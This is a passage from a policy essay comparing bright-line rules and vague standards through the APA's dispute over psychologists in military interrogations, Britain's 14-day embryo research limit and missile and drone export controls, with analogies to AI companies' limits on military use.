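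On December 7, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate another use of Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* describes their complaint about Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. The evidence again comes from a leak. The groups cite a whistleblower's internal Microsoft records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. This case is harder to judge than the archive of calls because, although the app collects data on a great many civilians, Israel could call it ordinary administration, and Microsoft would have to decide what counts as surveillance.

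## American psychologists and military interrogation

American psychologists argued over limits on military work long before AI companies did. The American Psychological Association, their main professional body, had more than 120,000 members in 2015 and writes an ethics code for them. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government held suspected terrorists at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, and at secret CIA sites abroad. It authorised "enhanced interrogation techniques" such as sleep deprivation and painful stress positions. The CIA also used waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a strapped-down prisoner's face. Psychologists took part in or advised on some of these interrogations, and the association had to decide what its code allowed.

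The association had no product to sell to the armed forces, but many of its members worked for them. The Pentagon was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave the profession many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. In the 1990s it also trained about ten psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, a right the profession wanted everywhere. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues compared the Pentagon to a "rich, powerful uncle" in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015). The association could still defy the Pentagon, as it did in 1991 when it stopped taking Pentagon advertisements because the armed forces discriminated against gay men and lesbians. It kept to this simple rule until 2004.

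### Orders that overrode the code

The American Psychological Association's *2002 Ethics Code* took effect in June 2003. Its Standard 1.02 covered conflicts between a member's ethical duties and "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority", which the association understood to include military orders. Members had to make known their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict, but if they failed, they could obey the law or the order without breaching the code. The standard worked much like an "any lawful use" clause, because it let the government's rules override the stricter limits of the people working for it. Critics called it the "Nuremberg defense", after Nazi war criminals' plea that they had only followed orders.

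According to Hoffman and colleagues, the drafters were concerned with demands for patients' records. Therapists were receiving subpoenas in child custody cases and could be held in contempt if they refused. Military psychologists could face a court martial for withholding a patient's file. The drafters proposed the new wording in October 2000, eleven months before the September 11 attacks. They wanted to help psychologists facing these demands, but they wrote an exception broad enough to cover far worse orders. An exception limited to disclosing records would have solved that problem.

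In August 2005 the association's Council of Representatives, its governing assembly, told the ethics committee to consider tying the exception to "basic principles of human rights". Those words appeared only in the code's introduction, which did not bind members. The committee rejected the idea, and the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, obstructed the change for four more years. The Council then set a deadline and amended the standard in February 2010. It deleted the permission to follow the law and added that nobody could use the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights" (Coalition for an Ethical Psychology, 2011). Physicians for Human Rights welcomed the change, which it had sought since 2006, in *American Psychological Association Closes Loophole in Ethics Code*.

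"Violating human rights" is still a standard open to interpretation, and two lawyers could disagree about whether keeping a prisoner awake for one night meets it. But after 2010, a psychologist's commander could no longer settle that question with an order.

### The 2005 task force

On November 30, 2004, the New York Times reported Red Cross allegations that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". The American Psychological Association responded by setting up a task force on ethics and national security. About 70% of the 111 psychologists nominated had no military or government post. The selection committee nevertheless chose nine voting members, six of whom worked for the Pentagon (one as a contractor), and a non-voting chair.

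Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, had influenced the choice of the task force's Pentagon members. The day before the committee met, she gave Behnke a letter that named five of the six. Her husband, Russ Newman, ran the association's most powerful department and spoke forcefully at the task force's meeting. Neither he nor the officials who knew about the conflict of interest disclosed it.

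The task force met for less than three days in June 2005 and agreed on twelve statements, which the American Psychological Association published in its *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005). Under these statements, psychologists could advise interrogators, but they were to keep their own activities "safe, legal, and ethical" and strive to use methods that were also effective. The statements did not list any forbidden techniques. Truthout points out that the phrase "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" already appeared in the Pentagon's operating procedures for psychologists at Guantánamo.

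Under the one flat prohibition in the statements, psychologists could not take part in, help with or train anyone in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. This rule was less clear than it looked, because people were arguing about what "torture" meant. In 2002 the Justice Department had told the CIA that psychological harm counted as torture only if it lasted "for months or even years". On that definition, a psychologist could help an interrogator keep a man awake for four days, as long as nobody expected lasting damage. Some task force members wanted to build international human rights standards into the code and others thought US law should be "the touchstone", and the report recorded that they could not agree.

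An early draft had gone further by prohibiting psychologists from advising on techniques that would cause psychological distress, except for a "clear, legitimate purpose" such as preventing violence. Interrogators could nearly always claim such a purpose, so the rule would have prevented little. Several Pentagon members still objected. Morgan Banks, the chief psychologist of the Army's special operations command, wrote a replacement by hand, asking psychologists only to be "mindful" that a detainee might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

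The task force also had to choose between a rule and a standard for medical records. Reporters had described psychologists searching detainees' files for phobias that interrogators could exploit. The task force let psychologists read the files but not use them "to the detriment of the individual's safety and well-being". Banks argued that a psychologist might need to know, for example, that a detainee was diabetic before an interrogator rewarded him with a sweet. Gregg Bloche, a psychiatrist and law professor, later urged Behnke to ban access altogether. An auditor could have enforced Bloche's rule by checking who had opened a file, but enforcing the task force's standard meant finding out how a psychologist had used the information in a secret interrogation.

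### Why the guidelines stayed general

A decade later, the association's board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at the firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. Over nearly eight months, his team of six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They could not compel testimony and had no security clearance, so their evidence is much stronger on the association's own emails than on what happened in interrogation rooms.

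Hoffman and colleagues concluded that Behnke had kept the guidelines general on purpose and had secretly coordinated this with Banks and other Pentagon officials. His main aim was to please the Pentagon, but he and other leaders also wanted good publicity and more work for psychologists. With a specific list, these aims would have conflicted. If the association had allowed sleep deprivation, newspapers would have reported it, and if it had banned the practice, the Pentagon might have objected.

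Some people from the Pentagon wanted the report to be vague, but Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist on the task force, thought it would achieve little unless it said when a psychologist could inflict pain or distress. Michael Wessells, one of the three outside members, also pressed for specific limits, though much stricter ones than Lefever wanted. Wessells signed after Behnke promised a casebook of examples within four to six months. Nobody had started it when Wessells resigned in January 2006. Behnke drafted 30 pages in 2011 and planned to post them "quietly, very quietly" on the association's website.

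The general wording also made members harder to discipline. In December 2007 someone filed a complaint alleging that psychologists under Colonel Larry James, another task force member, had taken part in abusive interrogations at Guantánamo. The association's investigator recommended closing the case. He doubted that the 2002 code had given members notice that they could not help create "a degree of disorientation". The uncertainty protected the accused in this case, although a standard can also deter people who are unsure where the limit lies.

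In June 2006 the Pentagon gave psychologists priority over psychiatrists as advisers to interrogators, as the leaders of the American Psychological Association had wanted. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary who signed the instruction, said the association's "clear support" had influenced the decision. The American Psychiatric Association had not been as supportive, and its members lost most of this work. For a professional body, refusing the Pentagon meant losing jobs to a rival profession, a much milder penalty than Anthropic faced.

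Hoffman's team found that the association's leaders had strong reasons to suspect abuse and had deliberately avoided finding out more. The team did not find that they knew of an enhanced interrogation programme, and could not conclude that they had meant to support torture.

### The members' vote of 2008

Ordinary members tried to set a firmer limit. In 2008 they forced a vote of the whole membership by petition, and it passed a resolution that psychologists could not work in places that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. In February 2009 the Council considered how to apply the resolution. By then, someone had inserted "unlawful" into the resolution's title, and the Pentagon had just reported that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions. James told Pentagon colleagues that the resolution would have no practical effect, because the Pentagon had no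 unlawful sites.

The petition banned psychologists from working in a certain kind of place, and where someone works is usually easier to check than how they behave. But it didn't specify who would decide which places the ban covered. James's reading let the Pentagon decide whether it covered the Pentagon's own prison, much as OpenAI's contract limits autonomous weapons only where Pentagon policy requires human control.

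### The military psychologists' reply

The association published Hoffman's report on July 10, 2015. After considering comments, Hoffman later sent the board a revised version with an errata sheet (Hoffman, *Independent Review Report*). The association's military psychology division questioned the accuracy and completeness of what it called an "almost $5 million" review (Society for Military Psychology, *Hoffman Independent Review*). The psychologists criticised in the report said Hoffman had ignored Pentagon policies that had prohibited abusive techniques by 2005 (BuzzFeed News, *In A Shocking Vote, Psychologists Reject Plan*). Some of these psychologists had helped write the policies.

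If they are right, the 2005 guidelines did less harm than the critics believe, because a psychologist who followed Pentagon policy would already have had to avoid abuse. But Banks told Hoffman's team that some stress positions, such as holding a push-up, might still be acceptable. The objection also does not explain the secret coordination. An ethics code that only repeats an employer's policy gives no protection if the employer changes that policy.

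Banks, Dunivin and James, identified as retired colonels in the *Banks en banc opening brief* (2024), sued Hoffman, his firm and the association for defamation. A judge in Ohio dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the plaintiffs refiled it in Washington in August 2017 (The Psychology Times, *"Hoffman Report" Defamation Suit Continues in Washington, DC*, 2018). The trial court there dismissed it under a local law that protects speech on public issues. On November 13, 2025, the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals held in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) that the city's legislature had the power to pass that law, and it returned the case for further proceedings. The ruling did not settle whether Hoffman's account was accurate.

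### The 2015 ban

On August 7, 2015, four weeks after the report came out, the Council voted in Toronto to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations. Under the new policy, members "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" such interrogations for any military or intelligence body or its contractors. They also may not advise on conditions of confinement that might make an interrogation easier.

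The APA's Council voted 156 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, with seven abstentions and one recusal, according to APA Division 28's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015). A letter to members from APA Division 16 (2015) put the vote at 157 to 1, with six abstentions. Larry James cast the only vote against, according to *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation* (Rhodes, 2015). Anyone who opposed the ban had to do so publicly, because the Council had first decided to publish how each person voted. Only about 28% wanted this, but the rules required just 25%, according to Davis, a law professor who circulated the text.

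Steven Reisner, a Council member and longtime critic of the old policy, called the new prohibitions "clear" and "implementable" (Common Dreams (2015)). An investigator can apply the main prohibition by finding out whether a psychologist was in the room, which a visitor log might show, without having to decide whether a technique was cruel or effective.

Like most rules, the ban fits some cases badly. Banks and others had argued that a psychologist in the room could stop interrogators from gradually becoming more brutal, but the ban excludes that psychologist too. Hoffman's team had doubted that one person could both restrain an interrogator and help him succeed, but it accepted that some psychologists might manage it. The ban also does not cover domestic law enforcement, so a psychologist can still help detectives question a murder suspect.

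The Council also closed the 2009 loophole, which had allowed the Pentagon to avoid the ban by declaring the prison at Guantánamo lawful. It adopted definitions of torture and cruel treatment based on international human rights law, and it specifically named Guantánamo as a place where psychologists may not work, according to Just Security's *The APA’s Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists’ Complicity in Torture*. The only exceptions are for psychologists who work for the detainees themselves or for an independent human rights body, or who treat military personnel.

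By the end of 2015, the military had sharply cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo, the New York Times reported. The Pentagon also wrote to the association asking it to reconsider. A coalition of critics urged the association not to give way, in a reply that TRANSCEND Media Service reposted as *Preserve Do-No-Harm for Military Psychologists* (2016). The clear wording probably helped, because a commander could comply by moving staff to other duties and the association did not have to inspect a classified prison.

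### An exception for treating detainees

Pressure for an exception began within a year. In August 2016 the Council considered letting members return to Guantánamo and other detention sites, then postponed the decision until February 2017 (The Colorado Independent, *Do No Harm*, 2016).

On August 8, 2018, the Council voted on a narrower proposal that would have let military psychologists treat detainees. Ferguson, who wrote an account of the meeting, understood that it did not extend to interrogations. The association's board and its military psychology division both supported it. Clear rules tend to blur in sympathetic cases like this one, where a prisoner with severe depression might go without a psychologist because of a policy meant to protect him.

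Nine rights groups opposed changing the policy, saying in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2018) that the existing one sent "a clear message" about protecting detainees. There was also a practical reason for caution, since a detainee may not be able to tell whether a psychologist in uniform is there to treat him or to study his weaknesses. In 2005, even the task force had told psychologists not to combine the two roles.

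The Council rejected the proposal by 105 votes to 57, with 15 abstentions. The military psychologists, sensing that they might lose, had first tried to refer it to a working group, but that motion failed by 55% to 45% (48 Hills). If a simple majority was enough, 25 of the 105 opponents would have had to change sides for the proposal to pass. The Council also agreed to publish the military psychology division's response to Hoffman's report alongside a timeline of the dispute, which gave the critics a hearing without changing the ban.

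There is no public evidence that the association has loosened the policy since. A 2016 amendment strengthened the standard on avoiding harm in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2016) by prohibiting participation in torture and defining it. The American Psychological Association (2024) has also drafted a full revision of the code. However, the 2015 ban is a Council resolution, so a later Council could amend it.

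### Wording, scandal or a weaker tie

The scandal explains why the ban passed. Critics had campaigned for about ten years and had got Standard 1.02 repaired in 2010, but Behnke had watered down the Council's 2006 and 2007 resolutions on interrogation. Once Hoffman published the emails, almost nobody on the Council would defend the old policy. The scandal explains the 2018 result less well. Three years after the report, about 35% of those voting for or against wanted an exception, compared with one person in 2015. The two votes were on different questions, so opinion may have changed less than the totals did, but it was no longer nearly unanimous.

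The wording seems to have mattered more by then. Because the policy named Guantánamo, its opponents had to ask the Council openly to let military psychologists back in. They could not get the same result by adding an adjective to a title or reinterpreting "safe". The 2005 ban on torture had been just as absolute, so this policy's advantage came from basing the limit on plain facts that the Pentagon did not control.

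It is harder to say how much the association's tie to the Pentagon had weakened. The armed forces still employed many psychologists, and the military psychology division kept lobbying for them. But the Pentagon had far fewer detainees to question than in 2005, so it had less reason to press for help with interrogation. The Pentagon is not known to have punished the association for the ban.

The people making the decision had also changed by 2018. In 2005 a few officials who valued the Pentagon's goodwill chose the task force. The board adopted its report as policy by email within a week, without waiting for the Council to meet. In 2018 the board again favoured the military psychologists' position, but the Council had the final vote, and most of its members did not depend on the Pentagon for work. An AI company's executives rarely need the consent of a body like the Council to amend a contract.

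## The 14-day limit on embryo research

In Britain it is a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An inspector can apply this limit by counting days, so it is closer to a pure bright-line rule than anything an AI company is known to have agreed with a military customer. Parliament enacted it in 1990 and had not changed it by early December 2026, and more than a dozen countries have a similar limit in law. For most of that time, however, scientists could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to break it.

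### Choosing a number

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm meet outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF often leaves spare embryos, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1979 an ethics board advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare suggested allowing research up to the 14th day of development. The limit never became American law, but scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

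The British government set up its own inquiry in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Warnock report (Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, 1984) listed several limits that people had proposed.

| Proposed limit | Event in development | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| about day 6 | the embryo begins to implant in the womb | some groups, not named |
| days 11 to 13 | implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
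| day 14 | none given | British Medical Association |
| day 17 | early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| a few days before day 22 or 23 | the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | people who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, credits the idea to Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee. At about day 15, a heap of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. This is also the last point at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so McLaren could argue that an individual begins there. Stopping at day 14 left a margin of about a day.

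Warnock (2017) later explained that the committee set the limit in days, rather than at the appearance of the streak, because compliance would be easier to check. If the law referred to a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could answer that it was developing unusually slowly, and an expert would have to investigate every such case. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and everyone can keep records. The committee also recommended a regulator, now the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which inspects those records. A laboratory could still falsify a date, but its staff would know that it had broken the law, whatever they thought of the experiment.

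Parliament put the biological stage into the 1990 Act, which forbids keeping an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". The term can be ambiguous, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, has pointed out. The Act therefore treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whatever the embryo looks like. If the streak appears sooner, the limit applies sooner. This drafting is useful because the stage gives the reason for the limit and the number of days settles arguments about when it has been reached. A weapons clause could likewise require real human judgement and state that an approval given in under, say, ten minutes does not count.

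Even counting the 14 days requires a rule. The committee did not count any time an embryo spends frozen, so a laboratory that freezes one on day 5 and thaws it three years later has nine days left.

### Why 14 and not 13

The committee admitted that it could not derive its answer from biology. Development is continuous, each stage depends on the one before, and no single stage marks the point where research must stop. But the committee thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Warnock later accepted that the charge of arbitrariness was "partly justified". She wrote that the number of days was not chosen at random, but could have been slightly different.

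Cavaliere recounts that critics on both sides agreed that nobody could find a morally important difference between embryos of 13, 14 and 15 days, and used this against the limit. Some supporters of research concluded that it should continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive, while opponents concluded that it should not happen at all. Both groups also complained that the committee had avoided the question of when an embryo becomes a person.

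The committee deliberately avoided the question of the embryo's moral status because its 16 members could not have agreed on an answer. Three opposed any embryo research, and four more objected to creating embryos for research. Under a principle such as "respect for the embryo", the same disagreement would have returned with every licence application. People who disagreed about why embryos matter could still agree on when research should stop, and once they had agreed, 14 days was a natural focal point.

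Warnock also thought only a fixed limit could block a slippery slope. When Parliament debated the 1990 Act, opponents predicted that scientists would soon disregard the limit, as they said had happened with limits on late abortion. She answered that the two cases were too different. A late abortion can involve a woman in desperate circumstances, which gives people a reason to allow an exception. Nobody is in that position when an embryo in a dish reaches day 15, so the limit rarely produces the kind of sympathetic case that blurred the property rules Rose described. Patients who have had repeated miscarriages may one day benefit from longer research, but no patient's treatment depends on keeping a particular embryo for another week. Military limits are more likely to face such cases, because a commander can cite an incoming missile as a reason for an exception.

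### Twenty-six years without a test

When Parliament set the limit, scientists could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Cavaliere puts the record before 2016 at about seven days, and Warnock puts it at nine. By any of these figures, embryos died well before the law required anyone to destroy them. Greely calls the limit "a truly academic issue" for most of its history in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022).

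The limit's survival until 2016 is therefore weak evidence that bright lines last, as is the survival of Anthropic's two prohibitions before the Pentagon objected to them. Warnock wrote that her opponents could now argue that the rule had remained intact only because nobody had the technique to break it.

Setting the limit early did have an advantage. In 1984 no laboratory had invested money, equipment or careers in research on embryos past day 14, so no one lost anything when the committee chose a number. By the time scientists wanted to study embryos for longer, the limit was a criminal law with a regulator to enforce it. An AI company that negotiates its limits after the customer has installed the product is in a much weaker position.

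The rule may also have slowed research in a way that nobody could measure. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours a longer limit, argues that the current one discourages projects that even approach 14 days, because permission and funding for them are harder to get. If so, scientists might have learned to grow older embryos sooner without the rule.

### The experiments of 2016

In 2016 two teams, one at the University of Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and both stopped before the 14-day limit. The Cambridge team would have committed a crime by continuing, while the Rockefeller team was following a convention that had never become federal law. The limit therefore also held where it was voluntary, the first time scientists came close to it.

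Some scientists and ethicists immediately called for a longer limit, arguing that the research was useful and had become possible. Cavaliere objects that these arguments need more scrutiny, and that the limit is valuable because it is a compromise between people with incompatible views. If legislators extended the limit as soon as scientists could reach it, people who had accepted the compromise might reasonably feel that it had never restrained anyone.

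Warnock herself was more reluctant. Scientists had persuaded her that even two or three extra days could teach them a surprising amount, but she still wanted to keep the limit for the time being. She feared that reopening the law would give opponents of all embryo research another chance to attack it, and admitted that her "timidity" had "everything to do with politics". Her position is an example of Volokh's slippery slope inefficiency.

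The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop in 2017 on whether to extend the limit and found no strong reason to expect rapid progress from research beyond 14 days. In a YouGov poll for the BBC that year, 48% of 1,740 people favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it at 14, 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether, and the rest did not know.

### One number, two kinds of rule

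Many scientists follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body. The 2016 version stated the 14-day limit explicitly. In May 2021 the society removed culturing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited work. Specialised reviewers may now consider such a project if local law permits it and the public supports it, as *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* explains. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* adds that the society wanted scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussion first.

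The society thus replaced a rule with a standard five years after the rule had begun to matter. Under the standard, someone has to decide what counts as public support and whether a particular experiment justifies the extra days. The guidelines defer to local law, so British scientists were still bound by Britain's 14-day limit.

The procedures for changing the two limits better explain why only one changed than the wording does, since both limits used the same number. The society had already revised its guidelines in 2016, and a working group took up the subject again because of what *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* calls "rapid progress" in the science. To change the British limit, a government has to find parliamentary time for a subject that divides its own members, and then both houses have to vote. According to an article in PoliticsHome,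 the 1990 Act has been updated only once. The earlier calculation about annual reviews also supports this explanation, since a rule that people rarely reconsider has fewer chances to be dropped.

But the society and Parliament differed in other ways. The society represents researchers, some of whom would benefit from a longer limit, while Parliament also answers to voters who oppose embryo research. The society's decision was also easier, because it did not by itself authorise any experiment. And the society writes for many countries with different laws, so it had a reason to leave the final decision to each country. Writing a limit into a statute probably makes it last longer, but this comparison can't show how much longer.

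American policy on risky virus research also moved from a general stop to case-by-case review, and then partly back. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It allowed exceptions for urgent work, and the National Institutes of Health eventually exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had first halted. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and had a panel weigh the risks and benefits of individual proposals. Only a handful reached the panel, partly because funding agencies first had to judge which experiments could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous virus. After the Covid-19 pandemic made this research far more controversial, officials wrote a broader policy, but in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension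 and a stricter replacement. These changes resemble the shifts between clear and vague rules that Rose found in property law. But the 2014 pause was a weaker limit than the embryo rule from the start, because the government meant it to be temporary and applied it only to federally funded work.

### From 14 days to 28, then 30

By the 2020s embryos in British laboratories could survive to the 14-day limit, and laboratories were destroying them because the law required it. In November 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, acknowledged the argument that scientists should first do more with the days they already had, but on balance recommended that Parliament extend the limit. It proposed 28 days, and an international group of experts later published a "roadmap" to the same figure, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*.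 Danielle Hamm, the director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, warned that Britain could fall behind other countries if its rules did not keep up. Google used a similar argument about international competition when it dropped its list of forbidden AI uses.

The case for 28 days depends less on the embryo than the case for 14 did. From about day 28, scientists can sometimes study tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion. Between day 14 and day 28 they have almost nothing to study, so they call this period the "black box" of development. Greely also bases a limit of four or five weeks mainly on when laboratory embryos would be crucial for research. This reasoning supports stopping at about that stage, because scientists need laboratory embryos less once they can get other tissue. But it also ties the limit to researchers' needs, which can change. If donated tissue became scarcer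 or proved unsuitable, the same argument would support a later limit.

On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went slightly further and recommended a legal maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form. Each team would have to justify a limit for its own project within that maximum, and the HFEA would approve it and make it an enforceable condition of the licence.

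Under the proposal, a team studying the neural tube might get permission for 26 days, and another team might get 19 for a different question. The regulator would use judgement to set each limit, but an inspector could then enforce it by counting days, as now. A team may later ask for 28 days, then 30, but it can't get 31 without an Act of Parliament. The proposal therefore combines a bright-line maximum with case-by-case decisions below it. By Kaplow's reasoning, case-by-case review is preferable when there are few cases. British IVF patients donated only 675 embryos to research in 2019, down from about 17,000 in 2004, so the regulator is unlikely to face thousands of applications.

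Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticized the review in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She pointed out that scientists began asking for an extension when keeping embryos beyond 14 days started to look feasible. She suggested that the limit might never have been a moral constraint, only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also noted that the public hears about the benefits of longer research mainly from scientists, who have the most to gain from it. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, defended the review for consulting widely, including at a citizens' summit of 110 people.

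Smajdor is right about the timing, but an open change to the law would differ from the erosion that opponents predicted in 1990. They expected scientists to ignore the limit, and there is no sign that British scientists have. If Parliament accepts the recommendation, it will weaken the limit by amendment, after a public review and a recorded vote. Some ethicists consider this a proper use of a limit, which they compare to a fence where society can stop and decide whether to go further. The Pentagon's suppliers, by contrast, have mostly changed their terms in private negotiations, and outsiders learned the details later from leaks, lawsuits or selected extracts.

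The people asking for change were also much less powerful than a defence ministry. Scientists, a charity and eventually the regulator, the HFEA, argued for a longer limit, but no single customer was pressing for one. Nobody could put pressure on Parliament or the HFEA by cancelling a major contract or declaring them a security risk. The limit's survival since 2016 shows that a statute can withstand ten years of scientific interest and public argument, but that is weaker pressure than Anthropic faced in February 2026.

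### Embryo models

Scientists can also study early development without embryos, by growing human stem cells into structures that imitate parts of an early embryo. The Warnock committee took fertilisation as the starting point of an embryo, but these "embryo models" are made without an egg or sperm. In Britain they fall outside the existing rules, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Scientists may therefore have to destroy an embryo on day 14 but can keep growing a model that resembles an older one.

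Like many bright-line rules, the limit misses some cases that its purpose would cover. Embryo models may do some good by reducing the need for real embryos, and the scientists who make them are not necessarily trying to evade the law. But a future model might be able to feel pain, one of the concerns behind the original limit, and a limit counted in days from fertilisation could not be applied to it because no fertilisation would have taken place.

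The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposes treating embryo models as embryos in law. It considers this disproportionate and says that a similar interpretation of the law has effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants Parliament to define embryo models separately and ban a few uses, such as implanting one in a person or an animal for reproduction. Regulators would test more flexible oversight for other uses. For now, British scientists have a voluntary code, which Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published in 2024.

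In 2025, four years after giving up its 14-day rule for embryos, the International Society for Stem Cell Research adopted a similar mixture of review and absolute bans for embryo models. *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* describes how the society tightened its review. The society had previously distinguished between "integrated" models, which imitate the whole embryo, and simpler ones. Reviewers must now examine every project that would produce an organised three-dimensional human model. Scientists must justify using a model, state in advance how long they will grow it, and return for another review if they want more time. The guidelines also prohibit putting any human model into a uterus or growing one in an artificial system that could bring it to viability.

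## Export controls on drones and AI chips

The 14-day embryo limit counts days, a unit that doesn't change as technology improves. Governments that control exports of weapons and computer chips often have to use less stable numbers, such as a drone's range or a chip's speed. Engineers can design a product to fall just under such a limit, and after a decade of progress the limit may cover quite different products from those it was written for. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the US controls on AI chips for China both combine such limits with official discretion. In both, the largest relaxations came when the US government changed how it treated products above the limit, without changing the limit itself.

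### A threshold, a presumption and a ban

The United States and six other countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They later extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, and it now has 35 members. It covers drones but not crewed aircraft. The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty, and each government applies it through its own export laws. Its strictest limits apply to "Category I" items, which include complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

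A Pentagon working group chose those figures in June 1983, according to a history quoted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A staff member at a US nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 300 kilometres by looking at a map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. An army there would want to launch from well behind its own front line and hit targets well beyond the enemy's. The group had reasons for its numbers, but slightly different numbers would have worked as well, as with the Warnock committee's 14 days.

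The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one only on "rare occasions", after getting binding assurances from the buyer's government and accepting responsibility for how the buyer uses it. The Guidelines prohibit any transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice".

A presumption is between a rule and a standard. The two numbers determine which exports get the strict treatment, as in a rule, but an official then judges whether a particular sale deserves an exception. The ban on factories leaves the official no discretion.

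All 35 members must agree to change the text, but each can interpret it alone, because the Guidelines leave each export to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. Nobody can punish a member for a bad decision. But members tell each other which exports they have refused, and under a "no undercut" policy they agree not to sell what another member has turned down.

### How the presumption weakened

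For about thirty years, most people involved treated the presumption as a ban. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former acting assistant secretary of state who worked on missile proliferation, writes that US policy from 1993 was stricter than the Guidelines and ruled out all Category I exports to countries outside the regime.

In March 2018 the United States proposed that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) move slower drones into Category II, where governments decide case by case without a presumption against the sale. The other members discussed the proposal for more than two years without reaching consensus. On July 24, 2020, the White House announced that President Trump would use "national discretion" to treat Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets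 MTCR Rules* reported that the change covered the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The administration said the old standards hurt American industry, gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left US partners with "subpar technology".

Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state responsible for the decision, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. Ford mainly argued that evidence can, by definition, overcome a presumption, as it can the presumption of innocence, and that people who read the presumption as a prohibition had made a "category mistake".

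Ford was right about the text, but the shared belief that members would almost never sell these systems had restrained them more than the text did. The United States could abandon that belief without amending the text. An AI company's staff might similarly treat a "presumption against weapons work" as a ban until a manager points out that a presumption allows exceptions.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and then went beyond it. A memorandum that President Biden signed on January 3, 2025 allowed more case-by-case approval of "certain" Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners" with strong export controls, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Its stated purposes included strengthening allies, supporting the US defence industry and carrying out AUKUS, the defence partnership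 with Australia and Britain. According to Van Diepen, it apparently ended the old refusal to sell to countries outside the regime. The administration did not release the full text (Breaking Defense, 2025), so outsiders can't easily check this or tell which missiles and partners "certain" covers.

On September 15, 2025, the second Trump administration said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The comparison has some basis, since an F-16 can carry far more than 500 kilograms beyond 300 kilometres, and the MTCR has never covered it because it has a pilot. But the change also removed the presumption of denial for the drones that were still subject to it after the 2020 policy. Sales still need case-by-case approval under the general US policy on arms transfers, which takes proliferation into account.

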